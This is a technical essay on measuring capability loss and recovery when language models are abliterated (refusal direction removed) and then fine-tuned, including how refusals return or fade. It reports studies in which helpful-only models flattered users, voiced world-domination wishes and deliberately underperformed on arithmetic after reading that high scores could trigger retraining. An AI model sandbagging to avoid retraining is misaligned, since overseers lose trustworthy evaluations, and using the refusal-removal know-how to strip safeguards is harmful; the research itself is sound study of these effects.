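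On the study's scale, the original model scored 0.87 ± 0.03 and the edited model 0.81 ± 0.04. After further training, the edited model scored 1.41. The loss was 0.06 and the gain 0.60, which would be a recovery rate of 1,000%.

If the margins are standard errors, the difference between the original and edited models has a standard error of about 0.05, so the loss is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. The researchers conclude that the improvement probably isn't a recovery of lost performance, and their figures support this. Even if the loss was real, nine tenths of the gain took the model beyond its original level, so it must have learned to do something that the original did less well.

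This was not an attempt at healing, and 20 tasks in one field can't show whether the edit had harmed the model elsewhere. But the same thing can happen in a healing run when the training data cover the skills being tested. The recovery rate then counts new learning as recovery, and because the rate isn't capped at 100%, readers get no warning that this has happened.

### Why few other runs have a recovery rate

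Many edited models have no loss to recover on the tests developers use. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* compared 23 altered versions of a small Google model, and 15 of them scored higher than the original on GSM8K.

In other cases, one of the three scores is missing because developers often publish only the final version of a model they have edited and trained further. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Thank you*, opened by snapo, a developer replied that he had abliterated several Gemma 3 models but had lost the copies made before fine-tuning. Anyone can still compare the final models with Google's originals, but a two-point drop wouldn't show how much training recovered. The edit may have lowered the score by two points and training recovered none of them, the edit may have lowered it by ten and training recovered eight, or training may even have caused the whole loss.

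Young tested two edited versions of Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO, without a benchmark score for the unedited model. The two versions scored 33.36% and 33.21% on GSM8K. Young takes this consistency as a sign that the edits preserved the model's abilities, but the scores would be just as consistent if each edit had lowered the score by ten points.

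## When does further training make the model worse, or bring refusals back?

Further training can reduce an edited model's capability far more than the edit did. In a 2026 comparison, a light edit of a small Google model did not lower its MMLU-Pro or GSM8K score. Two edited versions that developers then trained for role-play scored 7 and 27 points below the original on GSM8K. Training can also teach a model to refuse again. None of the studies cited here measured both capability and refusals in an edited model before and after healing, so it is unclear how often refusals return.

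### Training that costs more than the edit

The table gives percentage scores from DreamFast's *Gemma 4 E4B*, the comparison of 23 altered versions mentioned earlier. It includes the original model, one light edit and four versions that developers trained further. The strict GSM8K score counts an answer only if it follows a particular marker, while the flexible score accepts the last number in the response.

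| Version | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, flexible | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 57.9 | 39.7 |
| Light edit only | 44.2 | 87.9 | 88.9 | 56.9 | 37.0 |
| Deckard (edit, then role-play training) | 38.3 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 63.5 | 33.4 |
| Deckard Expresso (edit, then role-play training) | 32.8 | 60.4 | 81.0 | 65.1 | 34.0 |
| No edit, trained on Gemini's reasoning | 41.2 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 62.2 | 37.3 |
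| No edit, trained on Claude's reasoning | 31.6 | 69.8 | 73.4 | 63.0 | 37.9 |

Deckard Expresso's strict GSM8K score is 26.5 points below the original's, but its flexible score is 7.0 points below. About three quarters of the apparent loss in arithmetic therefore comes from formatting. The remaining 7.0 points are about five times the standard error of the difference, so the model also solves fewer problems. Deckard's flexible score fell by 2.5 points, which could be chance.

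Formatting can't explain the MMLU-Pro losses of 5.7 and 11.2 points, because the models did not have to write anything on that test. The role-play models also failed to finish their responses more often. On 400 harmful prompts, Deckard reached the 8,096-token limit 50 times and Deckard Expresso 90 times, while each of the three lightest edits reached it at most once.

The edited model that each role-play version started from is uncertain. DreamFast describes Deckard only as an edit made with Heretic, one of the tools in Young's 2025 comparison, followed by role-play training. The three lightest Heretic edits all scored at least 43.4% on MMLU-Pro and 87.9% on GSM8K. If Deckard started from any of them, training lowered its scores by at least 5.1 points on MMLU-Pro and 7.7 on GSM8K. If it started from a more damaging edit, the edit caused some of that loss.

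Training is the more likely cause, because unedited models also got worse. The version trained on Claude's reasoning lost 12.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 17.1 on GSM8K after SFT on only 2,300 examples. DreamFast thinks the training overwrote Gemma's own way of reasoning. The scores can't confirm that, but they show that a small dataset, even one that looks good, can do more harm than most abliteration edits.

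All four trained versions beat the original on HellaSwag by 4.2 to 7.2 points, but their MMLU-Pro scores fell, so HellaSwag alone would have suggested that the training helped. The light edit had lowered the TruthfulQA score by 2.7 points, and the role-play models scored lower still, so there is no sign that their training repaired the one clear weakness the edit tends to leave.

These developers were not trying to heal the model, and role-play data is an odd choice for restoring arithmetic. The healed Daredevil model finished within two points of its original on GSM8K. The Gemma results are better read as a warning about further training after a light edit. If the edit hasn't lowered the model's score on a test, training has no loss to repair there but can still lower the score.

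### How training data can teach refusal again

Refusals can return, as they did after SFT in the experiment by Glass and colleagues. That experiment did not measure capability, so it can't show whether training that repairs benchmark scores would also bring refusals back.

Refusals in the training data are the most direct way for further training to bring refusals back. SFT raises the probability of every token in its examples, including those in "I can't help with that", and it pushes hardest on tokens the model gives low probability. The push on a token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. Suppose an edited model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and a typical token in a helpful answer a probability of 0.95. The values of 1 − p are then 0.99 and 0.05, so the push on the refusal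 token is about 20 times as strong. A few refusals can therefore have a disproportionate effect, at least until the model has learned them.

Refusals may also spread to requests unlike those refused in the data. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that a model trained on refusals learns to refuse in response to cues in the wording of the refused requests, some of which are harmless. For example, if most of the refused requests in a dataset began with "How do I make", the model might start refusing requests for recipes.

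An answer can teach caution without containing an explicit refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* splits safety answers into the refusal and the reasons for it. Training on the reasons alone kept models safe and reduced their refusals of harmless requests. Healing data with no stock refusal phrases could therefore teach a model to hold back if it contains enough cautious explanations.

### Why preference data can pull both ways

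DPO trains a model toward the preferred answer in each pair, so its effect on refusal depends on whether that answer refuses or complies. General preference datasets may contain both kinds of pair. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) looked for the features that predict which answer people chose in seven such datasets. In HH-RLHF, an answer that engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing was 14 points less likely to win, after allowing for length. In LMArena, where users vote between two models' answers, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset.

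Developers often mix datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that mixtures may send contradictory signals. A fairly small number of pairs can have a large effect. The researchers reversed the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly favoured unsafe answers over refusals, and the accuracy of a reward model trained on the dataset rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test, where guessing would give 25%. A reward model only scores answers, so a chat model trained on the same pairs might change less.

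HH-RLHF's annotators were also 14 points less likely to prefer answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. The TruthfulQA results suggest that some edited models need to relearn how to say that nobody knows. Training on preference data like this could teach an edited model to refuse harmful requests again, while making it more willing to invent answers to questions nobody can answer, such as who composed a nursery rhyme.

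UltraFeedback, another common dataset, seems to lean slightly away from caution. *Helpful or Safe?*, an analysis of its labels, rescored 500 random pairs with three automatic judges. Two general-purpose judges agreed with the dataset's choice 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a safety judge agreed only 45.2% of the time. That is slightly below the 50% expected by chance, so many of the pairs probably carry little information about safety.

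*Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* gives no count of refusals among the preference pairs used in the Daredevil run, so it is unknown whether training on them pushed the model toward refusing or away from it.

### Refusals that the data did not contain

Refusals might return even if the healing data contains none. Some base models, which are trained to predict text but not to chat, already refuse harmful requests. One guess in the forum thread *base llms refuse too* is that Gemma 2 does so because Google filtered unsafe material out of its pretraining data. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, trained several base models only on harmless mathematics conversations. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects, and some often refused harmful requests.

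An edited chat model differs from a base model, but it may also keep what it needs in order to refuse. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight unedited chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. Before training, they fitted linear probes to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same probes afterwards. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated the two almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

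The change came later, at the last token before the answer begins, where the probes kept a median of 38% of their original separation in the versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The weakened versions still represented a request as harmful, but less of that information reached the point where they started to answer. If abliteration leaves a similar gap, healing would only have to reconnect an edited model's existing knowledge of what is harmful to refusing. Cao and colleagues tested no edited models, so this is a guess.

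A model can also learn to refuse without its old refusal direction. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeatedly found a refusal direction, erased it from the residual stream along with all earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. After ten rounds, erasing all ten directions from Llama 3 8B raised the share of harmful prompts it answered from 0% to only 1%. When each round of training erased only the latest direction, erasing all ten at the end raised the share to 97%. The training also works with low-rank adapters.

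That was deliberate safety training, with 5,000 refusals in the data, more than a healing run would normally include. But it fits the finding by Glass and colleagues that refusals can return while the edit stays in the weights.

### Harmless training often weakens refusal

By contrast, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points in 84 of the 138 versions that Cao and colleagues trained, even though all the data was harmless. The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. With low-rank adapters on the seven main models, it appeared in 54 of 63 runs on general or programming instructions, but in only 3 of 42 runs on school mathematics or medical exam questions.

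One explanation is that instruction datasets teach a model to do what the user asks in general, while exam questions teach a narrower habit. If so, healing an edited model on mathematics might be less effective at preventing refusals than healing it on general instructions. Repeating a run with a different random seed also changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a single healing run is weak evidence for any claim about refusals.

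These results come from models that initially refused most harmful requests, so their refusal rates could fall a long way. An edited model that refuses only 6% of the time is already near zero, so any large change would have to be an increase.

The Gemma comparison includes two edited models that were then given role-play training, Deckard and Deckard Expresso. They refused 18 and 21 of 400 harmful prompts, compared with 277 for the original model and 18 to 36 for the three lightest edits. The training did not visibly bring refusals back, but without refusal counts for the exact models it started from, a small rise, such as from 5 to 18, can't be ruled out.

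One other version in the comparison refused 277 prompts, as many as the original, although its name indicates that it descends from a Heretic edit. Training may have restored its refusals, or the published weights may never have contained the edit. Measuring how strongly the weights write along r̂ would help to decide. Training seems to reverse little of an edit, so if these weights write along r̂ as strongly as the original's, that would suggest the edit was never there.

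### What happens when training forbids refusal

A developer might try to prevent refusals from returning by training the model to comply with harmful requests. Researchers call models trained this way helpful-only models, and laboratories use them to test for dangerous capabilities because an ordinary model may refuse the test questions. Khursheed and colleagues studied helpful-only models and found changes well beyond refusal.

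The researchers first examined five existing models: helpful-only versions of three Claude models, a helpful-only Qwen model called Jinx and an abliterated Qwen3.5. When asked harmless questions, Jinx sometimes suggested crimes or expressed a wish for world domination. The abliterated model showed milder signs of misalignment. Like most of the others, it also went along with users who expressed delusions.

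Qwen's developers train it to avoid topics sensitive to the Chinese government. The abliterated model stopped refusing to discuss them, but its answers often strongly favoured the government. These answers were unreliable, as were those that replaced refusals in Kazei's experiments.

Because the developers of most of these models have not published their training methods, the researchers trained their own models. They used SFT and reinforcement learning on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and added mathematics problems to preserve general ability. The resulting models showed some misalignment, which generally grew as training went on. They flattered users, often expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given, and kept complying with harmful requests even when instructed to refuse them.

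In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data. Harmful compliance stayed low and serious misalignment did not appear, which suggests that the compliance examples caused both, rather than fine-tuning in general. This is fairly reassuring about healing on harmless data, though the control models had never been abliterated.

Khursheed and colleagues reduced many of the problems by also training the models on a written description of a consistent helpful-only character. The models became less misaligned and more willing to refuse when instructed to, but they still often validated delusions. They also tended to ignore signs of distress. For example, if a user mentioned a bereavement before asking an unrelated question, the model might answer the question without offering sympathy.

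Adding synthetic documents about that character made the models deliberately underperform at arithmetic more often than the originals did when told that doing well would interfere with a goal they had been given. They occasionally did so without a goal, after reading that a high score could lead to retraining. Ordinary benchmarks don't include such reasons to underperform, but a low score from a model trained this way is not always evidence of lost skill.

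## What would a recovery rate have to show to reveal the damage?

A recovery rate is evidence of repair only if training helped the edited model more than it would have helped the original. Even then, the rate can't show whether the model regained its old ability or learned a replacement for it.

### The argument from fast recovery

When a little training restores a score, the edit may seem to have destroyed little. Learning arithmetic from nothing takes a great many examples, so an edited model that regains it after a few hours of training on general conversations can hardly have learned it from scratch. By this reasoning, the skill survived the edit and training only made it usable again.

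Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, report that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a "wrapper", a small change that makes a capability seem to have gone, and a few steps of training on a relevant task bring the capability back. But in their models the apparent loss came from training, and removing a direction from the weights may do a different kind of damage.

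Recovery also counts as fast only in comparison with how quickly a model would learn the skill for the first time. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in speech-recognition models in *Lost but not erased*. They trained a model on German and then switched it to French. Its accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as when they fed it shuffled audio. When they trained it on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a French model that had never been trained on German.

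The model had clearly kept something, but it still needed about 86% as many steps as a beginner. Someone who saw only its learning curve might have credited all of its progress to memory, when most of it would have happened anyway. A second baseline model had started with English instead of German. The German-first model needed 12.8% fewer steps than that one, so early experience of just any language explains little of the saving.

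Plantinga and colleagues then swapped groups of layers between the German-first model and the one never trained on German. Swapping the earliest layers reduced the advantage most. Mainly low-level sound processing had survived, so even a real saving doesn't mean that the whole skill was still there.

### Other ways to regain a score

Training may have added new skill. In the chemistry comparison described earlier, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* found a gain ten times as large as the loss from the edit.

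The model may also have become more familiar with the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models with up to 70 billion weights. For the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same test-like examples, both gaps shrank to about half a point. The newer models had apparently been trained more on that kind of task.

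Some of that practice concerned the answer format. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when the test scored the probability of each answer's text. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. Healing data full of lettered questions could therefore raise a multiple-choice score without repairing anything the edit had damaged.

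A third possibility is that fine-tuning produced a substitute for the original mechanism without undoing the edit. The experiment by Glass and colleagues makes this plausible, since refusals returned while almost all of the edit stayed in place. The substitute may be as useful as the original, or it may work only on problems like those in the training data.

### Training the original as well

To separate repair from general improvement, a developer needs four scores: the original and edited models, each with and without the same training. Let O and E be the original and edited scores before training, and O′ and H their scores afterwards. Then

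repair specific to the edit = (H − E) − (O′ − O)

Any new skill or familiarity with the test that raises both scores equally cancels out.

Suppose the original model scores 80%, the edited model 70% and the healed model 79%, so the ordinary recovery rate is 90%. If the same training raises the original to 85%, 5 points of the edited model's 9-point improvement are a gain the undamaged model also made. The remaining 4 points, or 40% of the loss, are the repair specific to the edit.

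The next table keeps the other three invented scores fixed and varies only the trained original's.

| Trained original | Original's gain | Repair specific to the edit | Share of the 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | −3 | 12 | 120% |
| 80% | 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 85% | 5 | 4 | 40% |
| 89% | 9 | 0 | 0% |

The ordinary recovery rate is 90% in every row. If the original model scores 89% after training, the edited model is still 10 points behind it, so training has repaired none of the difference between them. If the original scores 77% after training, the training has harmed it, and the ordinary rate understates the repair.

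The formula can also be written as (O − E) − (O′ − H), the gap between the two models before training minus the gap after it. The aim is to close that gap rather than to return the edited model to the original's earlier score, which the original might exceed after training.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether equal training would close gaps they had created themselves. They fine-tuned copies of older models on test-like examples, which put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points ahead on GSM8K. After they gave the copies and the originals the same further training, the gaps fell to 0.6 points. This shows that equal training can remove a difference that comes only from practice on test-like examples.

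In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. This raised the average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical rankings. Scores after equal training therefore seem to reflect something more general than readiness for one test. If an edited model still trails its original after both receive the same training, lasting damage is a more likely explanation than lack of practice.

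Labonne's cards for the healed Daredevil and Llama 3 8B Instruct models both lack scores for the trained original. Adding them would not have settled the Daredevil case. If each four-test average has an independent standard error of about 0.45 points, as estimated earlier, combining four averages gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is more than the 0.81 points lost in the edit.

The invented example has the same problem. On a test as long as GSM8K, the 4-point repair would have a standard error of about 2.2 points if the four errors were independent, so it would not be statistically significant at the 5% level, even though the edit had lowered the score by 10 points.

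Models with lower scores also have more room to improve. Suppose training halves both models' errors. The original rises from 80% to 90% and the edited model from 70% to 85%, so the formula gives 5 points of repair even though training cut errors by the same proportion in both. Comparing the odds of a right answer helps because they rise by similar factors, 2.25 in the original and 2.43 in the edited model.

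The training data matters too. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that SFT on different reasoning datasets can leave the same base model with substantially different scores. One four-way comparison measures the repair from only one dataset, and another might repair more or less.

The comparison also cannot distinguish restoring the original ability from learning a substitute. If the edited model learns a new way to do arithmetic and the original model does not because its existing method still works, the gain counts as repair specific to the edit. The same is true if the edit disrupted only the format of the answers and training corrected the format.

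### Further checks

A developer could apply the same edit along a random direction and then train that model too. If it loses and regains as much capability as the abliterated model, the damage probably has little to do with refusal. Random directions are a reasonable control because they barely overlap with the direction under study. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which examines how models decline to answer, the cosine between random directions and the abstention direction was within about 0.02 of zero in a 4-billion-weight Qwen model.

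A useful control changes the model without changing the behaviour in question. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), removing a random direction at all 80 layers altered 42 of 50 responses, but the type of response under study still appeared 19 times, compared with 21 before.

Random edits are not always so harmless. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* tested whether models could tell their own answers from text inserted by someone else. Qwen3-14B originally claimed 83.9% of its own answers and 42.1% of the inserted ones. Removing the refusal direction brought the two rates to 74.1% and 73.6%. Removing a random direction instead brought them to 84.8% and 87.6%, averaged over ten directions. This also closed the gap, but almost entirely by raising the rate for inserted answers. Testing only one random direction could have given a misleading result.

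Developers choose r̂ because activations differ strongly along it, so removing it usually disturbs the residual stream more than removing a random direction does. The random-direction control might therefore cause a smaller loss only because it disturbs the stream less.

A recovery rate should come from repeated runs because, as the earlier experiments on refusal showed, a different random seed for the edit or the training can change the result. Plantinga and colleagues trained at least three models for each condition, so they could give a 95% range of 12.3% to 16.2% for their 14.3% saving. Most healing results come from one run and have no such range.

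A recovery rate would have to cover tasks absent from the training data. If a model trained only on conversations regains both arithmetic and programming, restored access to old skills is a better explanation than new learning. If it improves only on the kind of task it practised, it is more likely to have learned something new or a narrow substitute for the old skill. Asking the same questions in another format would help show whether the model has only learned how to present its answers.

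Plotting each model's score against the number of training examples shows more than the final score does. If a skill is intact but hard to access, the score should rise early and then level off. If the model is learning the skill anew, the score should usually keep rising for longer. An early jump is ambiguous by itself because models can also learn an answer format quickly. If the original model makes the same jump, abliteration probably isn't the reason for it.

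### Relearning in unlearning research

Unlearning researchers try to make models forget selected material, such as dangerous knowledge, and treat fast relearning as a sign that the information remained. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that relearning speed alone has no reliable baseline, and they devise a stricter test.

The researchers chose facts that are almost no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. Since the retraining facts don't help in guessing the others, a model that gets the others right must still have had that information in its weights after unlearning.

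"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" defines the recovery rate differently from healing research, as the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Labonne's comparison doesn't include a retrained original. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was more than 88%, so most of the information had survived unlearning.

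Deeb and Roger also checked what a model would score if it had nothing to recover. They invented people with random birth years and retrained a Llama 3 8B model that had never seen them. Its accuracy on the birthdays held back for testing was at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Retraining can also recover little of the information. When the researchers taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods left a recovery rate below 35%. If the original model could give nearly all the birthdays, a model with no knowledge of them would have a recovery rate of about 30%. These two methods had either removed most of the information or hidden it too well for retraining to recover.

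Lucky guesses also inflate the recovery rate. If the trained original scored 65%, a model that knew nothing and scored 25% by guessing would still have a rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 57%, which is 80% of the way from the guessing score to the original's score.

Later work shows that relearning depends heavily on the retraining data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared retraining on text that shared the sentence structure of the forgotten material with retraining on text that matched the format of the test questions. The text with shared sentence structure restored nearly all of the forgotten information after about 24 steps, while the text in the test format had a much weaker effect. So answer format doesn't explain every fast recovery, and a slow recovery may mean only that the data was unsuitable. Daredevil's failure to regain its GSM8K score is therefore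 poor evidence that the edit destroyed any arithmetic ability.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses a better baseline, a "gold standard" model pretrained without the material to be unlearned. That model's learning curve shows how long the material takes to learn for the first time. The equivalent for healing would be a language model pretrained without any arithmetic, which would be far too expensive for most developers.

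The method in *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) is closer to abliteration, because it calculates its weight changes directly and then trains the model to recover. Leaving out the recovery stage lowered the MMLU score by 5.88 points, which suggests that recovery training can repair much of the damage. When the researchers dropped the constraint that protects forgetting, the MMLU score rose further, but accuracy on WMDP's dangerous-knowledge questions also rose, from 28.99% to 44.62%. Healing an abliterated model could similarly bring back its refusals.

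The comparison with unlearning doesn't hold for skills. Researchers can find facts that are independent of one another, but a model trained on one GSM8K problem learns methods that help it solve others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that, for this reason, their test doesn't cover abilities such as coding. Unlearning also deliberately lowers accuracy by a large amount, whereas many abliterated models lose only a point or two, which is too little to measure how quickly they recover it.

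A negative result is hard to interpret in either field. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest, even though all of them were still there.

### Healing after layer pruning

Layer pruning shrinks a model by deleting whole layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) used the word "heal" for the fine-tuning that follows. They trained low-rank adapters on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text. Models in the Llama 2 family kept most of their MMLU performance until about half of the layers were gone, then fell abruptly to chance.

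Gromov and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which layers to delete. One deleted a block whose output resembled its input, and the other deleted the deepest layers except the last. The second method did much worse before healing, but the two were almost equal afterwards. The researchers take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch where the remaining layers meet, rather than adding knowledge.

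That is a reasonable reading, since a small amount of web text is unlikely to teach 57 subjects. But equal scores after healing don't prove that the damage was equal, because training can hide a difference that becomes visible only when the damage is severe. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), two pruning methods that removed a quarter of the layers reached 60.5% and 59.6% of normal performance after healing. When they removed half, the same methods reached 42.2% and 31.2%, and deleting layers at random left 20.5%.

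Healing can also restore performance on one measure but not another. In experiments by Gromov and colleagues, it brought next-token prediction loss close to its original level even in models whose MMLU scores had fallen to chance level. A healed model may therefore produce fluent text without having regained its knowledge.

GSM8K scores fell with any amount of pruning. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tried to restore them under favourable conditions, training all the remaining weights on the original models' own solutions to GSM8K's training problems. The table gives the best scores they reached and the recovery rates those scores imply.

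| Model | Original | Pruned | Healed | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% | 72% |

A Mistral model reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning. The training taught the same task that the test measured, so some of these gains may be new learning, and the rates could overstate how much of the old ability returned.

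The remaining loss also appeared when the models didn't have to write long answers. The researchers gave them arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer. Average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 29% after the researchers removed a quarter of the layers, and healing raised it to 51.1%.

After training on the original model's answers to general prompts, one pruned Llama model kept about 90% of its multiple-choice performance but only 63.4% of its performance on tasks that require written answers. A full recovery on Labonne's mostly multiple-choice tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can still work through a problem.

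More training doesn't necessarily close the gap. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a public model made by cutting half the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and training the rest on about 94 billion tokens. After a little further training, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the score of the original Llama model. They treat this result as only suggestive because Minitron differs from their own models in several other ways.

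These limits may not apply to abliteration, because pruning does a different kind of damage. Removing eight of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers may leave the rest unable to do the same work. Abliteration leaves every layer in place, and even a small adapter could largely reverse it. If an abliterated model stays below its original on GSM8K after healing, the cause is more likely to be unsuitable training than a lack of capacity.
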